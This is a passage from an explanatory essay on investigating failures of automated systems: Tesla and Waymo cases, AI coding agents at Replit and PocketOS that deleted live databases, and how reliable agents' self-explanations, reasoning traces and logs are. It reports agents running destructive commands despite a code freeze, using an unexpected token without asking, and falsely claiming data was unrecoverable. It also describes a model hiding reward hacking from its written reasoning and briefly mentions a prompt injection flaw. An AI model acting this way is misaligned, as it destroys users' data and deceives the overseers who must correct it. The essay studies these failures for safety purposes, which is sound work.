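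Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI scribe writes a million notes a month across the country, and an update raises the share of notes with a wrong dose from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. That is about 33 wrong doses a day. If investigating the first one took 60 days, the scribe would have written about 2,000 by the time the investigation finished.

Continuous monitoring could catch the problem much sooner. If checkers compared 2,000 randomly chosen notes a day with the recordings, they would expect to find six wrong doses in three days, compared with 0.6 before the update. At the old error rate, six or more would turn up in only about one three-day period in 25,000. The supplier could restore the old version after about 100 wrong doses, before anyone knew why the new one had failed.

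Software would have to do most of this checking. If it wrongly flagged 1% of correct notes, it would flag about 20 of them a day along with two that contained real errors, and a person would have to listen to the recordings for all 22 or so. That is manageable, but if hospitals skipped this step, the false alarms would hide the change.

*Patient Safety in the Era of AI*, a July 2026 commentary from the US National Academy of Medicine, argues for this kind of automated measurement throughout health care. It describes the overall rate of patient harm as "resistant to change", despite successes such as fewer infections acquired during care. It suggests that a national system could use AI to find patterns across hospitals, but this plan has no results yet.

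Investigations can be slow, which is a good reason not to rely on them alone, but monitoring can't replace them. A rise in wrong doses could be caused by the model, a change to the list of drugs or a new microphone, and it's impossible to tell which from the rise alone. To find out, an investigator could run the recording behind one faulty note through the old and new versions several times each, which might take hours rather than weeks.

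Monitoring also counts only the errors that someone has thought to define. A system that checks doses will miss a scribe that records a mother's diabetes as her daughter's. A doctor's report may be the first sign of the problem, and an investigator can then work out what kind of conversation causes it. With that knowledge, the monitoring team can check thousands of notes from similar conversations to see how common the error is and whether it becomes rarer after a fix. Unlike the NRLS, the team would know both the number of errors and the number of notes in which one could have occurred.

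## Automated cars that repeated a failure after it had been explained

Two kinds of failure by automated cars recurred after someone had explained them. In Florida, two drivers using Tesla's Autopilot died nearly three years apart when their cars ran into trucks crossing the road. In Austin, Texas, driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, kept passing stopped school buses after Waymo had found a cause and updated every car. These failures recurred even though a company whose cars all run the same software can correct a fault in thousands of them within days, while a hospital may struggle to spread a fix between departments. Cars also record their failures in far more detail than an operating theatre does.

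Two federal agencies investigated both. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes but can't enforce them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and can demand a recall. The NTSB doesn't assign blame, and US law keeps its accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, so the NTSB separates explaining from judging more cleanly than most hospitals do.

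### Two crashes into crossing trucks

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, a truck turned left across a highway in front of a Tesla Model S. The car went under the trailer at 74 mph, which sheared off its roof and killed its driver. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) reconstructs the trip from 53 variables the car recorded. Autopilot controls speed and steering while the driver is supposed to watch the road, and this driver had used it for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes. In that time the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed seven warnings to hold the wheel, six of which progressed to a chime. He did nothing to control the car in the last 1 minute 51 seconds, although both drivers could have seen each other in time to avoid the crash.

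The car did not brake or sound a collision warning, because Tesla had not designed the system to recognise a truck crossing its path. The NTSB concluded that the truck driver should have given way, that the car's driver was relying too heavily on Autopilot, and that Autopilot's design had allowed him to do so. Tesla's manual told drivers to use automatic steering only on roads with entry and exit ramps, where no traffic crosses. But the software classed this highway, which has ordinary junctions, as a "preferred roadway" and would have let him set a speed of up to 90 mph.

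In September 2017 the NTSB asked Tesla and five other carmakers to stop drivers from using such systems in conditions they weren't designed for, and asked NHTSA to develop a way to check that the carmakers had done so. It also asked the carmakers to find a better way to tell whether a driver is paying attention, since people can touch a steering wheel without looking at the road. Its other requests were mostly about recording and reporting data. It repeated a 2013 recommendation that vehicles radio their positions to each other as a warning, which it thought might have changed the outcome at Williston.

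On 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 hit the side of a truck crossing a highway in Delray Beach, killing the Tesla's driver. He had switched on Autopilot about ten seconds before the crash, according to Overdrive's *Tesla sedan's Autopilot system was active at time of fatal crash*. He apparently wasn't steering for the last eight seconds, according to Levin (2019) in *Latest Fatal Tesla Crash Involves Autopilot System*.

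The NTSB gave almost the same probable cause as before: a truck driver who didn't give way and a car driver who relied too much on automation. This time it also named Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for, and NHTSA's failure to develop a method of checking carmakers' safeguards. The NTSB had recommended both measures almost eighteen months before the second crash. NHTSA had opened its own investigation after Williston, but closed it in January 2017 (NHTSA, *Automatic vehicle control systems*, 2017).

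Tesla responded to the first crash in September 2016 by sending every car an update that shortened the time before the first warning. After three warnings, the new version also switched off automatic steering for an hour or until the driver restarted the car. If the Williston driver had behaved the same way with this version, it would probably have locked him out of automatic steering before he reached the truck. But at highway speed with no vehicle ahead, the first warning still came only after two minutes, so a driver who took his hands off the wheel for eight seconds, as at Delray Beach, would not have seen it.

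Keeping Autopilot off roads with crossing traffic would have addressed both crashes. That would presumably rank as a strong action in the action hierarchy, while a warning ranks much lower because it depends on the driver. It might not have saved either man, since a driver who is steering can also miss a truck that fails to give way. Still, the NTSB's explanation of the first crash holds up well. The agency had warned that unless such systems can be used only in suitable conditions, "the risk of driver misuse remains". The weak point was the response, as it was at the hospital that put up a poster after a surgeon implanted the wrong lens.

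Two crashes aren't enough to calculate a recurrence rate without knowing how many miles people drove with Autopilot on roads with crossing traffic, and no public figure exists. The NTSB anticipated this problem in 2017, when it recommended that NHTSA make carmakers report the miles driven with such systems switched on.

### Why Waymo's cars passed school buses

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign. Texas law requires other drivers to stop and wait until the bus has finished loading or unloading. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus while children were getting off, and someone filmed it. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, which opened a federal investigation in October, lists a media report of the Atlanta case as its only incident.

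The table gives the main events.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases software containing the fault |
| Mid-September 2025 | The software reaches most of the driverless fleet |
| 22 September 2025 | First known violation that Waymo attributes to the fault |
| October 2025 | Waymo's engineers identify the cause |
| 5–17 November 2025 | Waymo updates all 3,067 cars |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files a recall with NHTSA |
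| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes a bus in Austin after a remote worker gives a wrong answer |
| 25 March 2026 | Another Waymo car passes a bus in Austin |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the update was adequate |

Most of the public evidence came from schools. By late November 2025, the Austin school district had documented 19 violations, according to an email from NHTSA to Waymo (Topka, 2025, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Atlanta's public schools recorded six, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026). Both districts reported violations to the police, who fined Waymo. Los Angeles, where Waymo also operates, had no documented violations, and other districts didn't answer questions from Education Week (2026). The lack of documented violations elsewhere could mean that the cars drove better there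 or that nobody was checking.

Waymo's engineers noticed that its cars were passing school buses more often and found a cause, which the company described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's software includes a feature that moves a car out of the way of "priority vehicles", including buses. The feature had not caused this problem until the August release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do next. After that, a car could stop correctly for a school bus, calculate that it might be blocking the bus, and drive on while the stop arm was still out.

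This is a good explanation by the counterfactual test. It identifies two conditions, the old feature and the new prediction method, and Waymo reports that the fault appeared only when the two were combined. It also suggests a specific change. The update stopped the software from prioritizing clearing the way over staying still for a school bus. Waymo also made other improvements to how its cars behave around buses, so even a clear drop in violations wouldn't have shown which change was responsible.

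The last car received the update eight weeks after the first known violation. The recall was a formality by then, because Waymo owns all the cars and had already updated them. But a fleet-wide update can spread a fault as quickly as a repair, and the August release had put this fault in every driverless car.

### Violations after the update

In December 2025, Waymo said it had found the software issue and believed its updates would fix it (Michigan Public, 2025). But the Austin school district had already counted five violations since Waymo wrote to it on 5 November to say that updates were in place, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. In one, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the bus was still in the road.

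Some of those five cars may not have had the new software yet, since Waymo was still installing it until 17 November. But The Washington Times (2025) reported that Austin officials pointed to at least three violations after that date. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road near schools when children were travelling, and that Waymo refused. This pause would have protected children even if nobody had yet found every cause.

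The best-documented later case happened on the morning of 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes it using video evidence. An empty Waymo car came towards a school bus that had its lights flashing and stop arms out, and the car stopped. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo moved, and nobody crashed.

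In this case a person gave the car the wrong answer, whereas the fault that Waymo explained in December, and had fixed, was in software that tried to clear the way. The two would look alike to a camera on the bus, because in both a car stops for the bus and then drives off too soon. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the old fault played any part here, and if it didn't, correcting it would have made no difference.

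"The assistant made a mistake" doesn't explain much either. An investigator would want to know how clearly the assistant could see the lights, how long they had to answer, and how often other assistants get this question wrong. The investigator would also want to know why the software needed to ask, and why one wrong answer was enough to send the car past a bus with its stop arms out. A strong corrective action might require the car to stay stopped while its own cameras detect the arm. The NTSB hasn't yet determined the cause. It is also examining the other Austin cases, including the March violation that Audacy reports in *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. School Bus Fleet reports a Senate investigation into the use of remote staff.

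### Did the explanation fail, or was it incomplete?

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a recall query covering 2,895 cars, which examines whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, but Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the agency is keeping the total confidential. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March.

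The fact that a majority of the incidents came after the update is weaker evidence about its effect than it seems, because the period after the update was much longer. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine school weeks before 17 November, and about 35 more passed before NHTSA opened the query. If NHTSA's count covers all of them, weekly incidents could have fallen by almost three-quarters and most incidents would still have come after the update.

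Suppose instead that the incidents stopped at the end of March, as Waymo's statement might suggest. Then all the later ones happened within about 15 school weeks, and the weekly number can have dropped by at most about 40% during that time. The drop per mile could be larger, because the fleet was growing. According to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026), the 2,895 cars are nearly three-quarters of those Waymo owns, which implies a fleet of about 3,900.

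Miles driven are a poor denominator here. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week when NHTSA opened its first investigation, but most of those miles involved no school bus. A more useful denominator would be the number of times a Waymo car met a school bus with its stop arm out, which neither Waymo nor NHTSA has published. Counting incidents per school week is a rough substitute, and it doesn't account for changes in how closely districts check their footage.

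If Waymo has had no citations since March, it has probably fixed something. Austin documented 19 violations in about three months of the autumn term, roughly one and a half a week. At that rate there would have been about 30 more between April and early November 2026, even excluding the summer holiday, so luck is very unlikely to explain having none. But a citation requires someone to spot the violation and the police to act on it, so violations could have continued without any citations. Waymo also hasn't publicly explained which change was responsible.

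The later incidents could mean that Waymo's explanation was wrong, that its update didn't fully remove the fault, or that other faults caused the same behaviour. The evidence so far suggests that other faults were at least partly responsible. The January case appears to have had a different cause, and Waymo attributed only 12 citations to the fault it described, all from before the update was complete. Safety researcher Phil Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall failed to fully address the problem, which is consistent with any of the three explanations.

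Waymo could probably settle much of this from its own logs, which should record whether the software had calculated, in each later incident, that the car was blocking the bus. If it had, the update didn't work. If it hadn't, the original explanation may have been correct for the incidents it covered, but it didn't explain every case of Waymo's cars passing school buses. Engineers who find one cause therefore need to check how many of the recorded failures it accounts for and keep investigating the rest. Waymo needed to do this before telling the school district that the problem was solved.

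Outsiders can't do this check on their own. After the Williston crash, the NTSB needed Tesla's software to read the car's data, and it concluded that nobody could independently verify such data without the manufacturer's help. Detailed recordings make a good explanation possible, but for now the company that built the system usually has to share them first.

Simulation has a similar limit. Engineers can recreate a street with a stopped bus and run the old and new software through it thousands of times. Waymo reports that it successfully validated its update before installing it, but doesn't say how. If its tests covered every way the software might try to clear the way for a bus, but always assumed that remote assistants answered correctly, the new software could have passed every test and still driven past the bus in January.

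### Waymo's safety record

Waymo's main reply to its critics is that its cars are much safer than human drivers. When it announced the recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* quotes a matching 92% reduction, along with the company's figures of 80% fewer crashes causing injury and 91% fewer causing serious injury. Waymo also says that the fault behind the recall caused no collisions, and that the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus.

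These figures come from the company itself and measure how often its cars hurt people on average. That average is a good reason to keep the cars on the road while engineers look for the remaining faults. But even if the figures are exactly right, they can't show whether the cars are safe around school buses. Encounters with children getting off a bus are a tiny part of all driving, so a serious fault there would barely affect the average, and it would appear in the crash figures only after a car had hit someone.

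A fairer comparison would be with how often human drivers pass stopped buses. Waymo's safety board looked at such rates before deciding on the recall, but the company didn't include them in its report to NHTSA. The January video suggests that people do it often, at least on that street. If human drivers do it more often than Waymo's cars, Waymo would have a stronger case for staying in service near schools. It would still have to find out why its own cars were passing stopped buses, but it could use the answer to correct all of them, unlike the five human drivers who passed the bus that morning.

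## A coding agent that deleted a live database

In July 2025 an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database after its user had repeatedly told it to change nothing. Replit, which made the agent, lets people build software by describing what they want in ordinary language. Replit holds the detailed records, as Waymo does for its cars. Outsiders know what the agent did but have little beyond its own statements to explain why.

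The user was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. He had spent more than 100 hours over nine days working with the agent to build an app around a database of business contacts. According to SaaStr's account, the database held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a ban on changing the software until further notice, and had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent queried the database, got empty results, and ran commands that wiped the live data.

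When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had run commands without permission and panicked at the empty results, according to Fortune (2025). It also told him that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, would not work because it had destroyed every version of the database. That was false. Lemkin wrote in an 18 July post, reproduced by LatestLY, that "the rollback did work". As The Stack points out, Replit had documented that rollbacks covered database changes.

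Public records of the case are unreliable even about whether the data was recovered. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an automatically generated entry in an incident database, describes "permanent data loss". Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit with the recovery.

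### Replit's changes and a second deletion

Two days after Lemkin's post, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced that Replit was giving each app separate databases for development and live use. Until then, Replit apps had used a single database for both testing and live customer data, which SaaStr had not realised. After the change, the agent could reach only the development database by default. Replit also made it easier to restore earlier versions, gave the agent access to the company's documentation, and began work on a planning-only mode in which users could discuss changes without the agent making any.

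These statements come from soon after the deletion, so they can't show whether the changes worked. Nine months later, a similar deletion happened at PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage their bookings and vehicles. According to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS*, a coding agent deleted the company's live database and backups on 24 April 2026. The agent was made by Cursor and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

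The agent had been working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reports that it ran into mismatched credentials and, without asking anyone, deleted a storage volume at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour crisis. TechYes' *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* (2026) reports that the agent had found an access token, a kind of password for software, and that PocketOS hadn't realised the token allowed such deletions. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway at first indicated it could not recover the data, but had recovered it by 27 April. Railway also broadened its policy of holding deletions for 48 hours before making them final.

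By the standards of the action hierarchy, the two companies' changes would probably rank as follows.

| Change | Company | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate databases for development and live use | Replit | Strong | The agent can't delete data it can't reach |
| Planning-only mode | Replit | Medium | It blocks changes, but the user has to choose it |
| Easier restoring of earlier versions | Replit | Medium | It limits the damage but doesn't prevent the deletion |
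| Documentation for the agent | Replit | Weak | The agent still has to consult it and apply it correctly |
| Broader 48-hour delay on deletions | Railway | Medium | It makes a deletion reversible, if someone notices in time |

SaaStr doubts that a planning-only mode would enforce a code freeze, since the agent could still make changes whenever the mode was off. Lemkin's eleven warnings would also rank as weak safeguards.

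Whether PocketOS repeated Replit's failure depends on how we describe that failure. In both cases an agent deleted live data while working on something else. But PocketOS already had a separate testing environment, and the token gave the agent access to live data anyway. Separating the databases is therefore a strong action only if the agent can't get credentials for the live one. Replit could have fully prevented such deletions in its own product without protecting PocketOS, which used different suppliers.

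Replit's case was not the first of its kind. Ezell and colleagues mention a 2024 case in which an agent with remote access to a user's computer made changes that left the computer unusable. We can learn almost nothing from three cases about how often such failures happen, because nobody has published the number of agents with this much access.

Replit could separate the databases without knowing why the agent had run the commands, because it needed to know only that the agent could reach live data. That is a fair reason not to spend weeks studying the agent's "thinking" before making an obvious fix. But separating the databases doesn't stop an agent from disregarding an instruction to change nothing, and the same agent might send emails or place orders that its user has forbidden. Preventing that requires finding out at least whether the instruction reached the model.

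### Causes that the public accounts leave open

Ezell and colleagues offer a way to organise the possible causes, borrowed from aviation, where investigators trace an accident from an individual's error back to the organisation's practices. Each of their three groups, described earlier, has subdivisions.

System factors come from the training data and feedback, the learning method, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or the scaffolding (the code that passes text between the model, the user and the tools). Replit's scaffolding let the agent run destructive commands without a person's approval. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools or the available information. Here, the agent's tools had access to live data, and its queries returned no results.

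Cognitive errors can occur when an agent observes, understands, decides or acts, and the public accounts do little to show which happened here. The agent may have overlooked the freeze, misunderstood the empty results as a sign that there was nothing to lose, decided that repairing the database mattered more than the instruction, or run a command that did more than it was supposed to do. If the freeze instruction had dropped out of the model's input, engineers could make sure it stayed there. If the model received the instruction and went ahead anyway, repeating it would be a poor remedy, and the software would have to block changes.

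The empty results are odd too, because the app's only database held more than a thousand records. A query might have looked for the wrong thing, or a connection might have failed without an error message. An earlier command from the agent might also have already emptied the database, in which case the "panic" came after the harm and can't explain it. According to The Stack, Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders can't tell which of these happened.

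Some causes fit more than one group. If a developer rewards an agent for the wrong thing during training, the fault lies both in the system and in how someone defined the task. Ezell and colleagues accept this overlap because the groups are meant to suggest corrective actions. In this case, PocketOS could have limited the token, Railway could have delayed the deletion, and Cursor could have made the agent ask first.

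Public information also doesn't explain why Copilot's model followed the hidden instructions in EchoLeak, the flaw described earlier. One clear system factor is that Copilot's scaffolding blocked neither the harmful email coming in nor the private data going out. Ezell and colleagues would want to see the text that passed through each component, the model's reasoning traces, and a record of Copilot's defences before and after the fix. An investigator could also use these to estimate the remaining risk.

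### What a log of the deletion would hold

The table shows an invented log for a deletion like Lemkin's. The last column gives an explanation that each entry would rule out.

| Field | Invented entry | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Versions and settings | Agent build 114, unchanged for six days | An update that morning changed the agent |
| Complete input to the model, 14:02:10 | Includes "make no changes without approval" | The instruction had dropped out of the input |
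| Description of the database tool | "Project database" | The description warned the agent that the data was live |
| Number of contacts, 14:02:11 | 1,206 | The data had already gone |
| Query and result, 14:02:11 | Contacts marked "live": 0 found, no error | The agent ignored an error message |
| Reasoning trace, 14:02:15 | "The database is empty, so I will rebuild it" | None on its own |
| Command, 14:02:19 | Delete and recreate all tables | A harmless command malfunctioned |
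| Account and approval | Agent's account; no approval requested | Lemkin approved the command |
| Number of contacts, 14:02:20 | 0 | Something else deleted the data later |
| Restore points | 13:30 the same day | Nobody could restore the data |

Suppose the records in this database are marked "active", so a search for "live" finds nothing. We could then infer from the log that a badly worded query returned no contacts, the agent concluded that the whole database was empty, and nothing stopped it from erasing everything. A transcript of the conversation would not have been enough, because it would not include the two counts of contacts.

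The log leaves one explanation, which engineers can test by restoring a copy of the database and running the agent again from 14:02:10. Suppose the agent deletes the data in 30 of 100 runs with the original empty query result, and in none of 100 when the query returns the contacts. The empty result evidently mattered. The engineers then keep the empty result but repeat the freeze instruction just before the agent acts. If the agent still deletes the data in 28 of 100 runs, repeating the instruction made no detectable difference, and the engineers have learned this before relying on it as a fix.

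To do this, engineers need the same model version, settings and scaffolding, and a copy of the data as it was at the time. They also need to know where to start, which is harder in a real log with thousands of steps. Researchers have begun to automate the search for that starting point.

Much of this information is too sensitive to publish, so Ezell and colleagues separate what a company should put in an incident report from what it should keep and show to investigators on request.

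| Information | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or parts that reveal nothing sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with times and anonymised user identifiers |
| System documentation and access | Exact versions, links to public documents, and harmless settings such as the random seed | Details of training and testing, a log of changes, and secure access to the system for serious cases |
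| Tools | Each tool's name, version, functions, instructions and access requirements | What the agent did with the tool, how it gained access, what came back, and the tool's state before, during and after |

Replit could report that its agent had a database tool, for example, but share the contacts in the database only with an investigator who needed them to rerun the incident. The user would have to supply some other facts, such as which accounts they gave the agent access to or which programs were on their computer.

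In many fields an investigator can at least interview the people involved. Lemkin and PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, both treated an agent as if it could be interviewed in the same way.

### Why an agent's own account is weak evidence

Replit's agent wrote in reply to Lemkin's questions that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and rated the damage 95 out of 100, according to Tom's Hardware. Crane titled his account of the PocketOS case *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He wrote on X, as lifeof_jer, that the agent had listed the safety rules it had broken.

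When a user asks a language model why it did something, the model writes a new answer based on the text in the conversation. It can't look back at the computation that produced the earlier action, but its answer is easy to mistake for a first-hand account. If the conversation shows a deleted database, a broken rule and an angry user, the model is likely to apologize whatever caused the deletion. It might produce much the same confession if given a log from a different agent, which engineers could easily test.

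The earlier reasoning may no longer be in that text. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic describes a fault that affected its coding agent in spring 2026. Engineers meant to save money by clearing the agent's old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour's break, but a bug made the software clear it again at every later turn. The agent went on working "increasingly without memory of why it had chosen to do what it was doing". If a user had asked it to explain an earlier edit, it would have answered without the reasoning behind that edit.

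Replit's agent also told Lemkin that nobody could recover the data, a claim he could check and that was false. SaaStr attributes this partly to the agent's lack of access to Replit's documentation on backups, so the agent filled the gap with a confident guess. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he knows now, he would have challenged the claim. There is no reason to trust the agent's explanation of the deletion more than its claim about recovery.

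Like the hospitals' verdict of human error, "panic" would be a poor explanation even if it were accurate, because it gives engineers nothing to change. The mention of empty query results is more useful, since engineers could restore the results and see whether the deletion still happens. Similarly, the PocketOS confession might help an investigator identify the rules in the agent's instructions, but it can't show why the agent broke them.

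### How often reasoning traces leave out what mattered

A reasoning trace is better evidence than a later confession because the model wrote it before acting. Ezell and colleagues describe a test in which an OpenAI agent's trace contained an explicit plan to cheat by skipping the checks on its code. But they also cite a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues as evidence that the reasoning a model writes is not always the reasoning behind its answer.

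Researchers can measure this by changing something in the input and checking whether the trace mentions it. Suppose a model answers 100 multiple-choice questions twice, the second time with a note beside each suggesting a wrong answer. If it switches to the suggested answer 40 times, far more often than it does between two runs without the notes, the notes caused most of the switches. If only ten of those 40 traces mention the note, the other 30 leave out the most likely reason for the change.

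Training also affects what a model writes in its traces, and a developer can damage this evidence by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalised a model for reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. By mistake, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

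An engineer who searched the traces for such terms would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had probably grown by a quarter. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. But each result comes from a single run, and the first run was small and wasn't part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other systems.

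The figures also help estimate how likely it is that a model took a shortcut when its trace mentions none. Suppose an investigator initially thinks it equally likely that the model did or did not take a shortcut, and that a trace never mentions a shortcut the model didn't take. If a share *s* of shortcuts go unmentioned, the chance that the model took one even though the trace mentions none is *s*/(1 + *s*). That is about 10% when *s* is 11.2% and about 27% when *s* is 36.4%. Reading the trace is still worthwhile in the second case, but clearing the model because its trace mentions no shortcut would be wrong more than a quarter of the time.

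Traces may become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that better base models are better at reasoning without writing it down, and that some kinds of training make models better at controlling what they write. OpenAI acknowledges that its measures are imperfect, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion after testing leading models before release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

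Ordinary software records the other entries in a log, such as commands and counts of contacts, so they don't depend on how the model describes its own actions. A complete log therefore becomes more important as traces become less reliable, but keeping one has drawbacks.

### Storage, privacy and retention

A log can become large because a model receives most of the conversation again at every step. If an agent takes 200 steps and each adds 1,000 words, storing every input in full takes 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200), or about 20 million words. Storing only the new words takes 200,000, but it would have hidden the bug in Anthropic's agent, since the log would contain reasoning that the model no longer received. A better method is to store each passage once and record which passages the model received at each step. Copying a whole database before each command could take far more space, but a count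 of its records takes almost none.

Privacy is harder to deal with. A full log of Lemkin's session might include details of more than a thousand executives who had nothing to do with the incident. A log from PocketOS might include the access token, which anyone who stole the log could then use. The company could replace the token with a label and a list of what it permits, which is all an investigator needs. Replacing personal details is riskier for an investigation, because an odd character in somebody's name might have caused a query to fail.

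Privacy rules can also prevent a company's own engineers from seeing the evidence. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the decline at first looked like normal variation. In the analysis quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic acknowledged that its tests had failed to capture what users were reporting. Its privacy practices had also "created challenges in investigating reports", because engineers had only limited access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Anthropic didn't say how much this delayed the investigation.

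Anthropic had similar trouble with its coding agent in 2026. On 4 March it lowered the default amount of reasoning, on 26 March it introduced the bug that cleared old reasoning, and on 16 April it added an instruction to write less. The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic's tests and its staff's own use of the agent again failed to reproduce the problems at first. These were new faults, so the 2025 repairs may well have held, but the same weakness in detecting faults returned after Anthropic had publicly described it.

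A dated list of changes helps to separate such overlapping causes. Anthropic also used the counterfactual test again, removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic withdrew the new instruction on 20 April. It also checked one of its corrective actions against the original failure by giving an AI code reviewer the changes that had introduced the memory bug. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not. This check covered only one bug, but hospitals can rarely test whether a new safeguard would have caught the last accident.

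Anthropic credited users who had sent feedback or posted examples that engineers could reproduce. At OpenAI, users can similarly include a conversation's identifier with a complaint so that staff can find the matching log. Feedback solves part of the privacy problem because users choose to share the conversation, but it covers only the failures they notice.

A log may be deleted before a user reports a failure. In May 2025, Ezell and colleagues found that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Thirty days is ample for a deletion that the user notices within minutes, but it would have been too short for the change of 4 March 2026, which Anthropic reversed after 34 days. Ezell and colleagues recommend a standard period that the company can extend for an investigation, and longer storage from the start for riskier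 work, such as handling money. Some laws, including the EU's AI Act, also set minimum periods.

OpenAI and Anthropic also offered some customers agreements under which they stored no data unless the law required it. Ezell and colleagues suggest limiting who can have these agreements. That could be difficult, because the customers with the strongest reasons to refuse storage, such as hospitals and banks, may also be those whose failures most need investigating. A customer can keep its own log of its prompts, the agent's commands and the state of its database. But that log might not show changes the developer made to the system prompt or the scaffolding, so an investigator would still need the developer's records to explain a failure caused by such a change.

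## Finding the step that made an agent fail

Before engineers can replay a failed run with one thing changed, they have to decide what to change, and even a complete log doesn't show which change to make. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotators spent 20 to 24 minutes reading each failed run, and some runs had more than a hundred steps. Researchers have therefore tried to automate failure attribution, which means identifying the component and step that caused a run to fail. Language models that read the logs usually pick a different step than human experts do. But the experts often disagree with each other too, and few studies have rerun the agent to check whether the models or the experts were right.

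### The Who&When benchmark

Much of this work builds on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. In such a system, several AI agents share a task. Typically one agent, the orchestrator, makes a plan and tells the others to browse the web, read files or write code. A failed run often ends with a wrong answer and no error message.

Several annotators read each log separately and then settled their differences by discussion, as Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *DoVer*. For each failure they named the agent and the step responsible for the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, give a formal version. Let τ be a failed run, and let R(τ, t) be the run that follows if someone replaces the action at step t with a correct one and the system continues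 from there. Let Ω be 1 for a run that succeeds and 0 for one that fails. In slightly simplified form, the decisive step is

t* = min { t : Ω(R(τ, t)) = 1 }

This applies the counterfactual test to each step. But the annotators judged what would have happened by reading the logs, without rerunning anything, so their labels are hypotheses too.

The benchmark study compared three ways for a language model to search a log. The model could read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found the error, or repeatedly narrow the log to the half it judged to contain the error. The best scores were 53.5% for naming the agent and only 14.2% for naming the step. Reading step by step worked best for finding the step. The logs averaged about ten steps for automatically assembled teams of agents and 29 for one hand-built system, so random guessing would find the step about 10% of the time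 for the assembled teams and 3% for the hand-built system.

Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, found that models had similar difficulty with 148 annotated logs from a wider range of tasks. The best model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%.

### Where later gains came from

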